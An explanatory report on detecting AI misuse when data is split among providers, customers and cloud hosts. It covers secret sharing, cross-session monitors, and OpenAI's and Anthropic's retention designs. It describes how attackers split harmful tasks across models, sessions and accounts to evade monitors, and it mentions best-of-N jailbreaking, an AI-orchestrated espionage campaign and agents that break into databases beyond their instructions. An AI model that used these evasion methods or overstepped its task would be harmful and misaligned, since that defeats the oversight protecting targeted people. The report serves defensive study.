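# Monitoring AI misuse when no single party can see everything

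## Who sees what in an AI service

Companies that run AI models look for misuse, such as fraud, hacking or help with weapons, mostly by using software to scan what users send and what the models answer. Staff then review some of what the software flags. The same text also contains medical questions and trade secrets, and a company that can search it for misuse can search it for any other purpose. Split monitoring is a way to detect misuse without any single party seeing all the information used. AI services already split information to some extent, though nobody planned it for this purpose. The way requests travel leaves different companies holding different facts that would help expose a misuser.

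### The path of a request

A homework app's chat assistant may run on another company's model. The company behind the app is the customer, and the company that runs the model is the provider. When a student types in a chemistry question, the customer sees the question, her email address, her payment card and her phone's network address. The customer's server then sends the question to the provider under the customer's account, so the provider receives the text with the customer's account, billing details and network address instead of the student's.

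| Party | Prompts and answers | User's identity | Payment | Network address | Harm that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Yes, in its own app | Whatever the user signed up with | The user's | The user's | Sometimes, through complaints |
| Provider, when the request comes through a customer | Yes | A code, if the customer sends one | The customer's | The customer's server | Rarely |
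| Provider, when the user comes directly | Yes | Name, contact details, date of birth | The user's | The user's | Rarely |
| Cloud host that runs the model itself | Yes | A code, if the customer sends one | The customer's | The customer's server | Rarely |
| Developer of a model that a cloud host runs | No | No | No | No | Rarely |
| Auditor | Only what a company grants | Usually no | No | No | No |
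| Government | Only through legal process or a company's report | Same | Same | Same | Often, through police and courts |

A provider knows far more about people who use its products directly. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company collects a ChatGPT user's name, payment information, IP address and device identifiers, along with everything the user types or uploads. That policy does not cover content sent through the API, the interface that connects a customer's software to the model.

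Providers have tried using pseudonyms to tell a customer's users apart. OpenAI asks customers to attach a "safety identifier" to each request, made by hashing the user's email address or internal ID into a fixed string that does not show the original. OpenAI can then block one user without learning who they are. Identifiers are optional, and a blocked user can return under a new account unless the customer prevents it. Customers have a reason to send identifiers, because without them OpenAI may suspend a whole organisation's access to some models over suspicious cybersecurity activity. With Anthropic's *User Profiles*, a customer can also supply a user's country, hashed email and account status, none of which Anthropic verifies. These measures all depend on the customer being honest, since a customer who is misusing the service can invent as many users as it likes.

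Other companies may also handle requests between the user and the provider. Vercel runs a gateway that forwards requests to several providers, and its *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes how a request carries the same pseudonym to whichever provider serves it. A gateway can therefore see one user's traffic across competing providers, which none of those providers can see alone. OpenAI relies on the network company Cloudflare to decrypt incoming traffic to its US and EU addresses.

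Cloud hosts make a bigger difference to who sees what. On Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon's cloud division AWS, the host runs the model and takes over the provider's role, while the company that developed the model receives neither prompts nor answers. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, runs automated detection over it, and may have its own staff review what the classifiers flag. Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access, but AWS carries it out, according to AWS's *Data retention*. The terms briefly gave Anthropic access to the data. InfoQ (2026) reported on them in June 2026, along with an objection from Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, that Bedrock's whole value lay in being a neutral place between companies and model providers. AWS has since stopped sharing content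 with developers.

Microsoft has a similar arrangement for the OpenAI models on its cloud. Its own employees review flagged prompts, and OpenAI does not receive them. Someone OpenAI has banned from ChatGPT could therefore keep using an OpenAI model through an application on Microsoft's cloud, and OpenAI would have no prompts that could reveal it. Even for a single model, who can see the data depends on how the customer reaches it. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic processes the data when a customer uses Claude through Microsoft Foundry, but AWS processes it when the customer uses Bedrock.

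A provider may see a request but be unable to review it later. By default, OpenAI keeps API prompts, responses and classifier results in abuse logs for up to 30 days. Some customers get zero data retention (ZDR), a provider's commitment not to store prompts and responses after processing a request. Even under ZDR, OpenAI scans images for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected ones for manual review, and Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to two years.

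Almost none of the parties involved in an AI service see the harm itself. A provider sees what users write and has to guess what they do. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) compares two cases. In June 2025 OpenAI suspended an account over conversations about gun violence but did not notify the police; in February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. In September 2026 Anthropic detected messages in which a woman in Florida threatened to attack the sheriff's office with a gun. It contacted the authorities, and an arrest followed. Both companies had the same kind of evidence when they made their decisions, and OpenAI learned what its evidence had meant eight months later.

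Governments see none of these conversations by default. In the United States, they obtain them through a warrant, an emergency request, or a company's voluntary referral of a user. Companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know of it, but they have no duty to search for it (de Mello Barreto, 2025, *Balancing Safety and Privacy*). Auditors get access only when a company invites them. In August 2026, Anthropic described letting three outside research groups investigate their own questions using roughly 250,000 Claude conversations, through a tool built to protect users' privacy. This was a research partnership and gave the groups no standing right of inspection.

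De Mello Barreto also points out that people banned by one provider can move to another, or use several at once to avoid detection. Better reading by any one company would not fix this. Companies could pool everything they see, but that would create a single party able to read nearly all of what people tell AI systems. Alternatively, they could divide the work so that each party learns only what its task needs. A small sum shows how this could work and where it can go wrong.

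### Adding counts without showing them

Three providers, A, B and C, have each flagged some requests from the same person. A has flagged 4, B none and C 3. They want the total and would rather not show one another their counts. (That they already know it is the same person is a large assumption, and matching accounts is a problem in its own right.)

The providers can use secret sharing, which splits a value into pieces that reveal nothing until enough of them are combined. In the additive version, the pieces add up to the value. The providers agree to drop hundreds from every sum, so that 104 counts as 4. To split its count of 4, A picks two random numbers between 0 and 99, say 61 and 27, and then chooses 16 as the last piece so that the three add up to 104. It keeps 61, sends 27 to B and sends 16 to C. The others do the same with their own counts.

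| | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C | Sum without hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A splits 4 | 61 | 27 | 16 | 4 |
| B splits 0 | 35 | 90 | 75 | 0 |
| C splits 3 | 12 | 48 | 43 | 3 |
| Each party adds its column | 8 | 65 | 34 | 7 |

Each provider adds up the pieces it holds and announces only that subtotal. The subtotals 8, 65 and 34 add up to 107, which is 7 modulo 100. To share a number *x* among three parties, the owner draws *r*₁ and *r*₂ at random from 0 to *m* − 1 and sets *r*₃ = *x* − *r*₁ − *r*₂ (mod *m*), where *m* is larger than any possible total.

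The pieces reveal nothing about A's count because A drew them at random. B received 27, and would have been just as likely to receive 27 if the count had been 0 or 40. Even if B and C compare their pieces before anyone announces a subtotal, 27 and 16 fit every possible count equally well as long as they don't have 61.

### Hidden inputs, revealing results and proof

The providers' counts are now private only in one sense. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) separates several aims that people often treat as one, and three of them matter most for monitoring.

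Input privacy means hiding the data from whoever does the computing. The sum achieves it.

Output privacy means limiting what a recipient can work out from the result. The sum does much worse on this. A can subtract its own 4 from the total of 7 and learn that the other two hold 3 between them. If B and C cooperate, they can subtract their 0 and 3 and get A's exact count. Better cryptography would not help, because the leak comes from the total they agreed to publish. With only two providers, each could work out the other's count from the total.

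Output verification means proving that the agreed computation was run. The sum does not prove this. If C announces 27 instead of 34, the total becomes 0, and neither A nor B can tell. C could also follow every step correctly but enter 0 instead of its true 3, giving a total of 4. Trask and colleagues treat that as a separate problem, input verification. It is an awkward problem for monitoring because a company may prefer not to admit how much misuse it has hosted.

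The tools in the following cases serve different aims, and a system that achieves one aim does not automatically achieve the others. Secure computation refers to methods that let several parties compute a result from their combined data without showing one another the data. Adding with secret shares is about the simplest example. Other methods can in theory handle any computation. Computing directly on encrypted data takes heavy processing, while protocols among several parties need less processing but many more messages.

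Private set intersection (PSI) is a form of secure computation for comparing lists. Two providers could use it to learn which banned accounts appear on both their lists and, usually, how long each list is, but nothing else about the lists.

A secure enclave is a hardware approach to input privacy. It is a protected part of a computer, designed to keep the machine's operator from reading its contents, so a provider could run a misuse detector there without its staff seeing the prompts. But the program inside can still send data out. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) notes that running software in an enclave does not by itself restrict its network traffic.

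Attestation is a signed statement from the hardware that identifies the program an enclave is running. It contains a digest, a short fingerprint of the software, which a remote party compares with the fingerprint it expects. This helps with output verification, but it does not show that the program does what it should. Someone the users trust still has to read the code to check that.

Threshold disclosure is a rule, enforced by cryptography or policy, that information is revealed only after a set number of matches, reports or approvals. Secret sharing can enforce this rule. A decryption key is split so that any five pieces can rebuild it, and each match releases one piece, so four matches reveal nothing. Similarly, the three providers could compute only whether their total had reached 5. They would learn that it had, but not that the total was 7.

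Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a system publishes. Systems usually meet this limit by adding random noise to statistics. It protects output privacy well for questions about trends, but it is poorly suited to finding a particular person because it is designed to hide each person's contribution.

Some privacy-preserving audits already work at scale. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (2025) describes how four independent researchers audited the recommendation systems of LinkedIn and Dailymotion, analysing over 80 million data points without access to raw user data. Trask and colleagues had foreseen such audits, in which an outsider learns only the results of "targeted tests". Detecting misuse this way is difficult because somebody has to know what to test for.

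### What the detector is looking for

Known-item matching compares activity with a list of things already identified as harmful, such as a banned account or a known abusive image. It suits PSI and similar methods very well because the question is fixed in advance and the answer is yes or no. Trask and colleagues give the example of a bomb-sniffing dog, which can report that a bag is safe without revealing what else is in it. But the dog would miss a bag of stolen passports because it is trained to detect only explosives. Classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories, are more flexible because they can recognise a harmful request in new words, but they too are usually trained on a set of harms that somebody chose in advance.

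Monitoring can detect repetition by counting requests against a fixed rule. For GPT-5, OpenAI sorted requests by risk. An organisation that repeatedly reached high thresholds got errors and a warning email, and it lost access to the model if the requests continued past a stated period, usually seven days. Several parties can apply a rule like this together by adding their separate counts, as in the earlier example, where 4, 0 and 3 flagged requests made 7. A rule that triggered review at 5 would catch that person, although no single provider would have. But the total omits any requests that the flagging missed, and it cannot distinguish seven requests from a burglar from seven by someone who teaches a course on locks.

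Open-ended search looks for novel misuse, which fits no existing list, rule or classifier category. When Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, its safety staff expected some harms, such as spam, and suspected there would be others they had not thought of. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (2025), Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues described a system for finding both. One model condenses each interaction into a summary of a few hundred tokens (word fragments). A further step combines hundreds of these summaries, typically from a single user, into a report on the overall pattern, citing particular interactions for a human to check. The instructions list harms but also tell the model to flag plainly harmful behaviour that is not on the list. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions had not explicitly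 covered.

Staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to decide whether harm was involved. Reports on whole patterns of use, which matter more for novel misuse, were harder to assess. Summarising does not make the material less sensitive, so Anthropic applies the same access controls to the summaries as to the original text.

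Sumers and colleagues give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site, or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers. Clicking a button isn't on any list of harmful actions, so a count of flagged requests would stay at zero. To tell the two apart, a person or a program has to read many harmless-looking requests from the same user together. If those requests went to three providers, or if a single provider deleted each one as soon as it had answered, perhaps no one could do that.

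## Misuse spread across sessions, accounts and companies

In January 2025 a man blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel, an attack that killed one person and injured seven. Beforehand he had asked ChatGPT, among other things, whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Almost everyone who asks that question wants to buy fireworks, and *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) uses the case to show how little a single request can reveal.

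A rough calculation shows how much a monitor loses by reading requests one at a time. Suppose one user in 100,000 is working on a harmful task, and that user is three times as likely as anyone else to make each request the task needs. One such request raises the odds to 3 in 100,000, and no provider would act on that. Ten of them, if they count as independent evidence, multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, giving a probability of about 37%. If the ten requests are split evenly among five accounts, the odds for any one account are only 9 in 100,000. If they are split evenly between two companies, the probability based on either company's records is about 0.24%.

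Much of the research on this problem starts from an experiment in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024). The experiment paired a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that mostly complies, to try to produce working programs with a deliberate security hole. Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone because it refused, and Llama 2 70B succeeded at best about 3% of the time because it wasn't capable enough. Together they succeeded in 43% of 300 examples, as judged by GPT-4. Opus did only harmless work in the combination, so a monitor could have read all its output without finding anything malicious. The gain depended on the pair. Mistral 7B, another of the weaker models, succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Opus.

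That experiment tested whether the combination worked, but not whether anyone could detect it. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues studied detection a year later. They pointed out that newer models answer the example tasks from 2024 without refusing, and an attacker has no reason to split a task that a model will do when asked outright. So they produced 50 harder multiple-choice biology questions, keeping only those that safety-trained models refuse and weak models get wrong. In 2026 researchers moved on from pairs of models to AI agents that carry out a task over many sessions or accounts.

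### Whether models refuse the parts

Monitoring for the whole task may still be needed as models improve, because the biology questions give some reason to doubt that better models will recognise the parts and refuse them. Asked the original questions directly, GPT-5 gave the right answer about 1% of the time, because it nearly always refused. But it answered 48% of the partial questions. With that help, a weak model got 45% to 51% of the original questions right, where guessing would get about a quarter. The answers helped less when the attacker already had a good model. Qwen3-235B, whose weights anyone can download, scored 73% with or without GPT-5's help.

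Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested the effect of splitting up a harmful request. They gave nine models two harmful objectives, a phishing kit and an incendiary weapon, and delivered each in three ways: all in one prompt, in parts over several turns of one conversation, or with each part in a fresh session. They ran every combination 20 times, for 1,080 runs in total. A run succeeded if the pieces together met at least half the items on a checklist for the finished product. On average, 18.7% of runs succeeded in one turn, 26% over several turns and 37.4% over separate sessions. The models also refused most often in one turn, less often over several turns and least often over separate sessions.

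Two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, showed no meaningful rise. At least for Gemini, the detailed results suggest that the model already complied often when asked outright, so splitting the request could add little, rather than that good safety training had solved the problem. Across all three delivery methods combined, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a central component of the phishing kit in 47% of runs, and GPT-5.4 did so in 30%.

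GPT-5.6 Sol comes closest to supporting the argument. It met none of the checklist items for the weapon, and none of the phishing items that required it to produce something. Claude Haiku 4.5 was similarly strict about phishing but met individual weapon items in 24% to 43% of runs. The larger Claude Opus 4.8 met them in 27% to 51%. So one of the nine models resisted both objectives, and two objectives are too few to show that it would resist others. An attacker can also choose which model to use. Isak and Dressman kept each attack within one model family, and expect that sending each part to whichever model resists it least would succeed more often.

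Refusing more of the parts would also mean refusing ordinary people, who send most of the same requests. The alternative is to answer the requests and track what they could be used for in combination.

### Memory across conversations

Monitors have become good at spotting harm that is visible in one place. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity as the model processes each token. When set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the classifier caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in its test, compared with 72.7% for a language model reading the text. But its training labels mark particular requests and answers as harmful, and a well-divided harmful task contains none that look harmful on their own.

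When all the parts of a misuse task fall within one conversation, a monitor can still do fairly well. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) introduces about 6,200 synthetic transcripts of an AI agent at work and tests 17 monitor set-ups on them. Some transcripts contain split tasks, some contain malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads, and others are harmless or end in a refusal. When allowed to flag 10% of the harmless transcripts, most monitors caught between 78% and 96% of the split tasks. The monitor that caught 78% saw only the agent's latest message, which suggests that many parts in this benchmark look suspicious on their own. Two monitors that read the whole conversation up to that point caught about 95%.

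A 10% false-alarm rate is high, since a provider with a million harmless conversations a day would have 100,000 false flags to deal with. Pramod and colleagues also checked whether the first flag came at a useful time, meaning after the agent first committed to something harmful but before it completed the overall goal. In one 72-message transcript, that window ran from message 25 to message 68. Monitors that judged the agent's actions first flagged within the window in only 33% to 50% of cases, mostly because they flagged too early, on preparatory steps.

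An early flag may interrupt innocent work if it stops the agent, but it is probably fine if it only adds to an account's record. However, with most of the models tested, the action-judging monitors still flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step, so the record would include harm that never happened.

Every transcript in that benchmark is a single conversation. When a user starts a new one, the monitor has to keep information from the earlier one. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues measured how much this helps using AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful item above a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing). Llama Guard 3, a standard safety classifier, scored 0.60 on single prompts from split tasks. Training it on examples of the same attack raised its score to 0.76.

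The monitor with memory keeps up to 30 of a user's most suspicious prompts from all conversations and shows them together to a model, which judges the user. With the trained Llama Guard as judge, the score was 0.79, hardly better than without memory. With the larger Llama 3 70B, memory raised the score from 0.71 to 0.86. Apparently the judge has to be capable enough to connect the prompts.

Memory made the largest difference for users whose history was mostly harmless. When one prompt in 1,000 was harmful and the monitors were set to catch 90% of misusers, 14% of the memory monitor's flags were correct, compared with 0.3% for the detector that read prompts one at a time. Across all the mixtures tested, only 13% to 19% of the memory monitor's flags were correct at that setting. The method also relies on harmful prompts looking at least slightly worse than the rest of a user's history, because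 a harmful prompt that looks entirely ordinary never gets into the buffer.

Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, avoids this by recording what the model produced and ignoring how suspicious the request seemed. Experts first break known attacks into components. After each session, a language model reads the assistant's answers and records which components they contain as a row of ones and zeros. Magnet combines the rows under the user's ID with a logical OR, so a component stays marked once it has appeared. If one session gives 1000 and a later one gives 0010, the user's record is 1010, or two components out of four. Magnet flags the user when the record covers a preset fraction of any attack's components.

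They compared it with two other detectors on 336 scenarios:

| Detector | What it judges | Attacks caught | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per session | Each session alone | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| Compression | The user's 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Magnet | Components accumulated over all sessions | 75.0% | About 95% |

Most of the gain comes from looking across sessions at all, since Magnet leads the compression detector by only three points. But when repeated material flooded the history, the compression detector's catch rate fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's stayed between 62% and 73%.

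Isak and Dressman give no false-alarm rate. They describe the test set as balanced, and if half the cases were attacks, the results imply about 6 false alarms among 168 harmless cases, or 3.6%. If a service had that false-alarm rate and one user in 1,000 was assembling something dangerous, about 98% of the flagged users would be innocent. A provider could use such flags to choose whom to look at more closely, but it could hardly justify using them to ban people.

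Magnet is also a form of known-item matching, and the Magnet paper acknowledges that the method finds only attacks whose components an expert has listed in advance. This limits an otherwise attractive way to split the work, in which a provider could in principle delete every conversation and keep only the ones and zeros, which reveal far less than the text. Reviewers would then have nothing to check a flag against, and a component of a novel misuse would leave no record to find later.

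### Links between accounts

Both of these monitors with memory rely on the assumption that one person uses one account. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues defend it by arguing that changing accounts takes effort and money, and that frequent changes may look odd. The effort and expense are unlikely to matter much to a well-funded group.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations' systems. The group, which Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025, succeeded in a handful of cases. AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The attackers' own software divided the operation into tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation, since a firm hired to test a client's defences might well send similar requests. The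 software also tracked the operation across many sessions.

Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At its peak the group was running several operations a second. No human could keep up that pace, and a provider could notice it without reading any prompts. Understanding the operation took longer. Over ten days the company mapped its extent and banned accounts as it identified them. Such an investigation requires records of earlier requests, which is the argument for the customer-held logs that OpenAI and Anthropic introduced in 2026. Anthropic has since analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that orchestration, more than technical skill, now separates high-risk actors from low-risk ones.

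In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a test version of this kind of operation. A weaker model supervised GPT-5.2 agents in separate accounts, none of which was given the overall aim. The supervisor solved none of a set of hard security exercises alone, but solved 37% to 40% with the agents. At modest false-alarm rates, a standard monitor caught nearly every task split within one conversation, but only 20% of those split across accounts.

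The researchers' monitor groups similar requests from all accounts as they arrive. When a group has collected enough mildly suspicious requests, a language model evaluates them together to determine whether they belong to one attack. About 99% of traffic skips this second step, so most users notice no delay. To test the monitor, the researchers hid attacks among 100 times as many harmless conversations and counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked any of its requests. The grouping monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and the standard monitor caught 55%, both with false alarms on 1.47% of harmless conversations. The advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew very large, and a real provider would have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each attack.

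Six people then spent two months trying to get past the monitor. It also caught some ordinary attempts to trick the model, because attackers reuse material when they switch accounts. The drawback for split monitoring is that grouping works here because one party can compare everybody's requests, and that party has to keep the suspicious ones in readable form in case a match turns up.

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) studied a harder situation, in which the provider has no payment, network or device data connecting the accounts and must rely on what they ask. It focused on campaigns that copy a model by collecting its answers through many accounts. Anthropic had reported one such campaign run through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In tests on real chat logs with simulated campaigns added, monitors that checked one account at a time caught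 essentially none of the campaigns. A monitor that looked for groups of accounts whose topics shift together caught the simplest campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%.

Ordinary users coordinate too. Hundreds of students ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's software sends near-identical prompts from several accounts. A monitor can detect a campaign only if it stands out more than the most distinctive innocent group that week. Khilar shows that if an innocent group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a fraction π of weeks, a monitor with false-alarm rate α can catch the campaign at most α/π of the time. With a 1% false-alarm rate and a lookalike group in half of all weeks, the limit is 2%. Lookalikes are easy to find. Small groups of accounts running a standard maths test, as a company comparing models might, set off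 one version of the monitor about 80% of the time.

Detection is harder in larger populations, where the same number of attackers makes up a smaller share of accounts. The successful tests used 50 attacking accounts in populations of at most 364. Where attackers made up 2.5% of accounts or less, Khilar found no detector that combined a usable false-alarm rate with a good chance of catching them. The same 50 accounts among 100,000 would be 0.05%.

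Outside information can help a monitor find more of a campaign's accounts. When the monitor already knew 30% of the accounts, it could find 96% to 100% of all of them from their queries, though this test assumed that it also knew the campaign's size and had ideally chosen thresholds. Payment and network records are the obvious source for that first 30%. When people reach a model through a customer's app, the customer holds those records and the provider has the queries, so neither can find the accounts well alone.

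### Links between companies

The espionage investigation covered only Claude. Anthropic says it had no visibility into other models, so its account of the attack would leave out any tasks the group sent to a competitor, and the company could not tell that they were missing. Providers do share some information. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that it disrupted from December 2025 to August 2026, and the company shared intelligence about them with authorities and industry partners where it thought this appropriate. But that sharing happens after one company has recognised an attack from its own share of the evidence. In the calculation with ten requests, a company that received five of them would have no reason to tell anyone. Earlier sharing, such as matching suspicious accounts between companies, has to rely on signals too weak for any one company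 to act on.

Pramod and colleagues note that the natural way to monitor a divided task is through the record of the agent that hands out the parts, because every part passes through it. When that agent belongs to a customer, the customer may hold the only complete record, even if several providers answered the requests. In the espionage case, the attackers ran the coordinating software themselves. The weaker models in the experiments with paired models and with separate accounts had downloadable weights, so an attacker could run them on a private machine, and linking every provider's logs would still leave out that part of the work.

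## OpenAI and Anthropic: logs held by the customer, detection run by the provider

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both argued that checking requests one at a time was no longer enough for their strongest models, and that monitoring needed a record to look back over. Anthropic at first kept this record itself, while OpenAI proposed leaving it with the customer. Within three months, Anthropic had announced much the same plan as OpenAI's.

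### The 30-day rule and the customers who refused it

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days' storage of all prompts and responses for its strongest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Customers whose contracts promised zero data retention (ZDR) had to turn storage on to use them. The two share one underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards, mainly in cybersecurity and biology. Weaker models kept their old terms. The rule changed nothing for users of Anthropic's consumer apps, because the company already stored their conversations.

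Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies the rule by citing attacks that can be detected only across many requests. One is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will get past the safeguards. If the safeguards stop each variation 99.5% of the time, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 500 has about a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰). A filter that keeps no record evaluates each attempt in isolation, so it misses a pattern that would be obvious long before the 500th attempt if the attempts were compared. Anthropic gave state espionage and data extortion as examples of larger campaigns that its classifiers could detect only by analyzing many requests together.

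By default, nobody at Anthropic could read the stored text. When automated systems flagged something, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a log they could not alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the rest after 30 days unless the law required it to keep the data.

Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 on these terms, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes reasoning tests for AI models, also declined because it would have had to expose its private test questions. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing proprietary data conflicted with privacy rules.

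The difficulty for customers was partly administrative. A bank that lets a new company store its data may have to notify all its own customers and rewrite contracts. Rules may also limit who can see the bank's privileged legal material or unpublished financial information, and even a carefully chosen Anthropic reviewer would not be allowed to see it. In an August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that customers used to ZDR would dislike the rule, and that it might lose business if competitors did not adopt it too.

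OpenAI did not follow Anthropic's rule. On 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with that rule, and on 22 September it began rolling the system out to API customers. Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September, after working on the design with more than 100 customers, including the largest US banks. EFS reached public beta in late November.

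In the meantime, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ordinary ZDR. For about twelve weeks, it therefore served them without the cross-request records it had said in June were necessary for detecting serious attacks. Anthropic may have considered these customers low-risk, since they had to qualify, but the arrangement was also a concession to customers who were refusing to buy.

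### What each design keeps

Under OpenAI's design, a request first passes through the automated checks that OpenAI already applied to ZDR customers, which judge each interaction separately. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the AI consultancy Convective, summarises the next steps from OpenAI's implementation guide. If a classifier flags the exchange or a sampling rule selects it, OpenAI's system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's own storage on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer may not set its storage to delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index entry and a pointer to the record, but no copy. If the customer has turned on its own encryption key, OpenAI cannot open the record with its key alone.

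Automated systems can then examine related exchanges together. If they find probable misuse, the customer receives a full alert, while OpenAI's staff receive only a safety signal with a category and a severity. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that this signal can help determine whether enforcement is necessary, and that staff cannot open the content even after a flag. A customer that disagrees with an enforcement decision can review its own records and choose what to send OpenAI in an appeal.

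Storing only a selection of requests protects privacy but makes it harder to detect misuse that is spread across many requests over time. If someone splits a harmful task into ten requests that each look innocent, no classifier flags any of them, and the sampling rule picks 5% of requests at random, the chance that it picks at least two of the ten is about 9%. Unless the requests look at least slightly suspicious, the monitor will usually have too few of them to link together.

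EFS seems to keep a fuller record. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes customers storing the model's inputs and outputs in their own cloud environments, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic and its cloud partners keep no copy once the transfer is complete. Software then analyses "a rolling window of traffic" (Anthropic, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*) for signs of serious misuse, including work on offensive cyber or biological capabilities and the use of stolen credentials. When it finds a pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which the security team can retrieve from the customer's storage or feed into the software that collects its other security alerts. The case contains no prompts or answers, so an analyst has to look them up in the customer's logs to find out what happened.

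Pogorelec also explains that the extra layer is meant to detect misuse spread across several sessions. In September Anthropic reported an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one AI agent delegated attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Checks on single requests would have had trouble connecting those sessions. Both systems are also meant to catch agents that exceed their instructions, for example by breaking into an internal database to finish a task. This can happen without anyone intending harm, and the customer is probably the best party to notify.

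EFS customers can choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. Anthropic doesn't charge for these options, but a customer that stores the data pays its cloud company for the storage and for each read by the monitoring software. The 30-day period was part of the plan in early September, although The Stack reported that customers would store the data under their own retention policies. If a customer could set a much shorter period, the window would shrink too.

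OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw ZDR for particular models and customers and replace it with one of two arrangements. Under Private Retention (formerly "Eyes Off"), OpenAI holds the encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and bars human review unless the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, which OpenAI uses only for investigating or preventing severe risks, its staff may read whatever the classifiers flag. In both cases, OpenAI notifies the customer in writing beforehand.

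| Arrangement | What is kept | Where | Who may read flagged text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June rule | All requests and answers, 30 days, longer if flagged | Anthropic, or the cloud host | Approved reviewers |
| Anthropic's EFS, with all options on | Requests and answers, 30 days as planned in September | Customer's cloud storage | Customer's staff |
| OpenAI's ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Flagged and sampled exchanges, 30 days | Customer's cloud storage | Customer's staff |
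| OpenAI's Private Retention | Flagged and sampled exchanges | OpenAI, encrypted | Nobody at OpenAI, unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | Flagged exchanges | OpenAI | OpenAI's staff |

Private Retention is closer to Anthropic's June rule than to the customer-held design, since the provider holds the text. OpenAI's August preview described storage on OpenAI's servers under keys that the customer controls, which would be a strong protection. OpenAI's current documentation describes the Private Retention logs only as encrypted and refers to a technical white paper for details. If the law can require human review, somebody must be able to decrypt the text, and it matters whether OpenAI can do so without the customer.

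OpenAI's exception for suspected child sexual abuse images, which it keeps for manual review even under ZDR, also applies to Private Retention.

Neither design covers everyone. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that OpenAI's system is for approved business and API customers, and that ZDR has never applied to consumer ChatGPT plans. Some of OpenAI's business features also do not qualify for ZDR, including the interface for OpenAI-hosted agents, which keeps abuse logs for 30 days.

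### Ten thousand false alarms

Suppose a provider handles 10 million interactions, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will raise 90 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred will be correct. For half of the alerts to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless interaction in 111,000. None of the monitors in the experiments on divided misuse had a false-alarm rate close to that low.

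A category and a severity are not enough to pick out the 90. The label "cyber, high" fits both a thief testing stolen passwords and a consultant hired by a bank to test its own. A person or an automated system has to read the text to tell them apart. A person spending five minutes on each alert would need about 840 hours, or 21 working weeks, to review them all.

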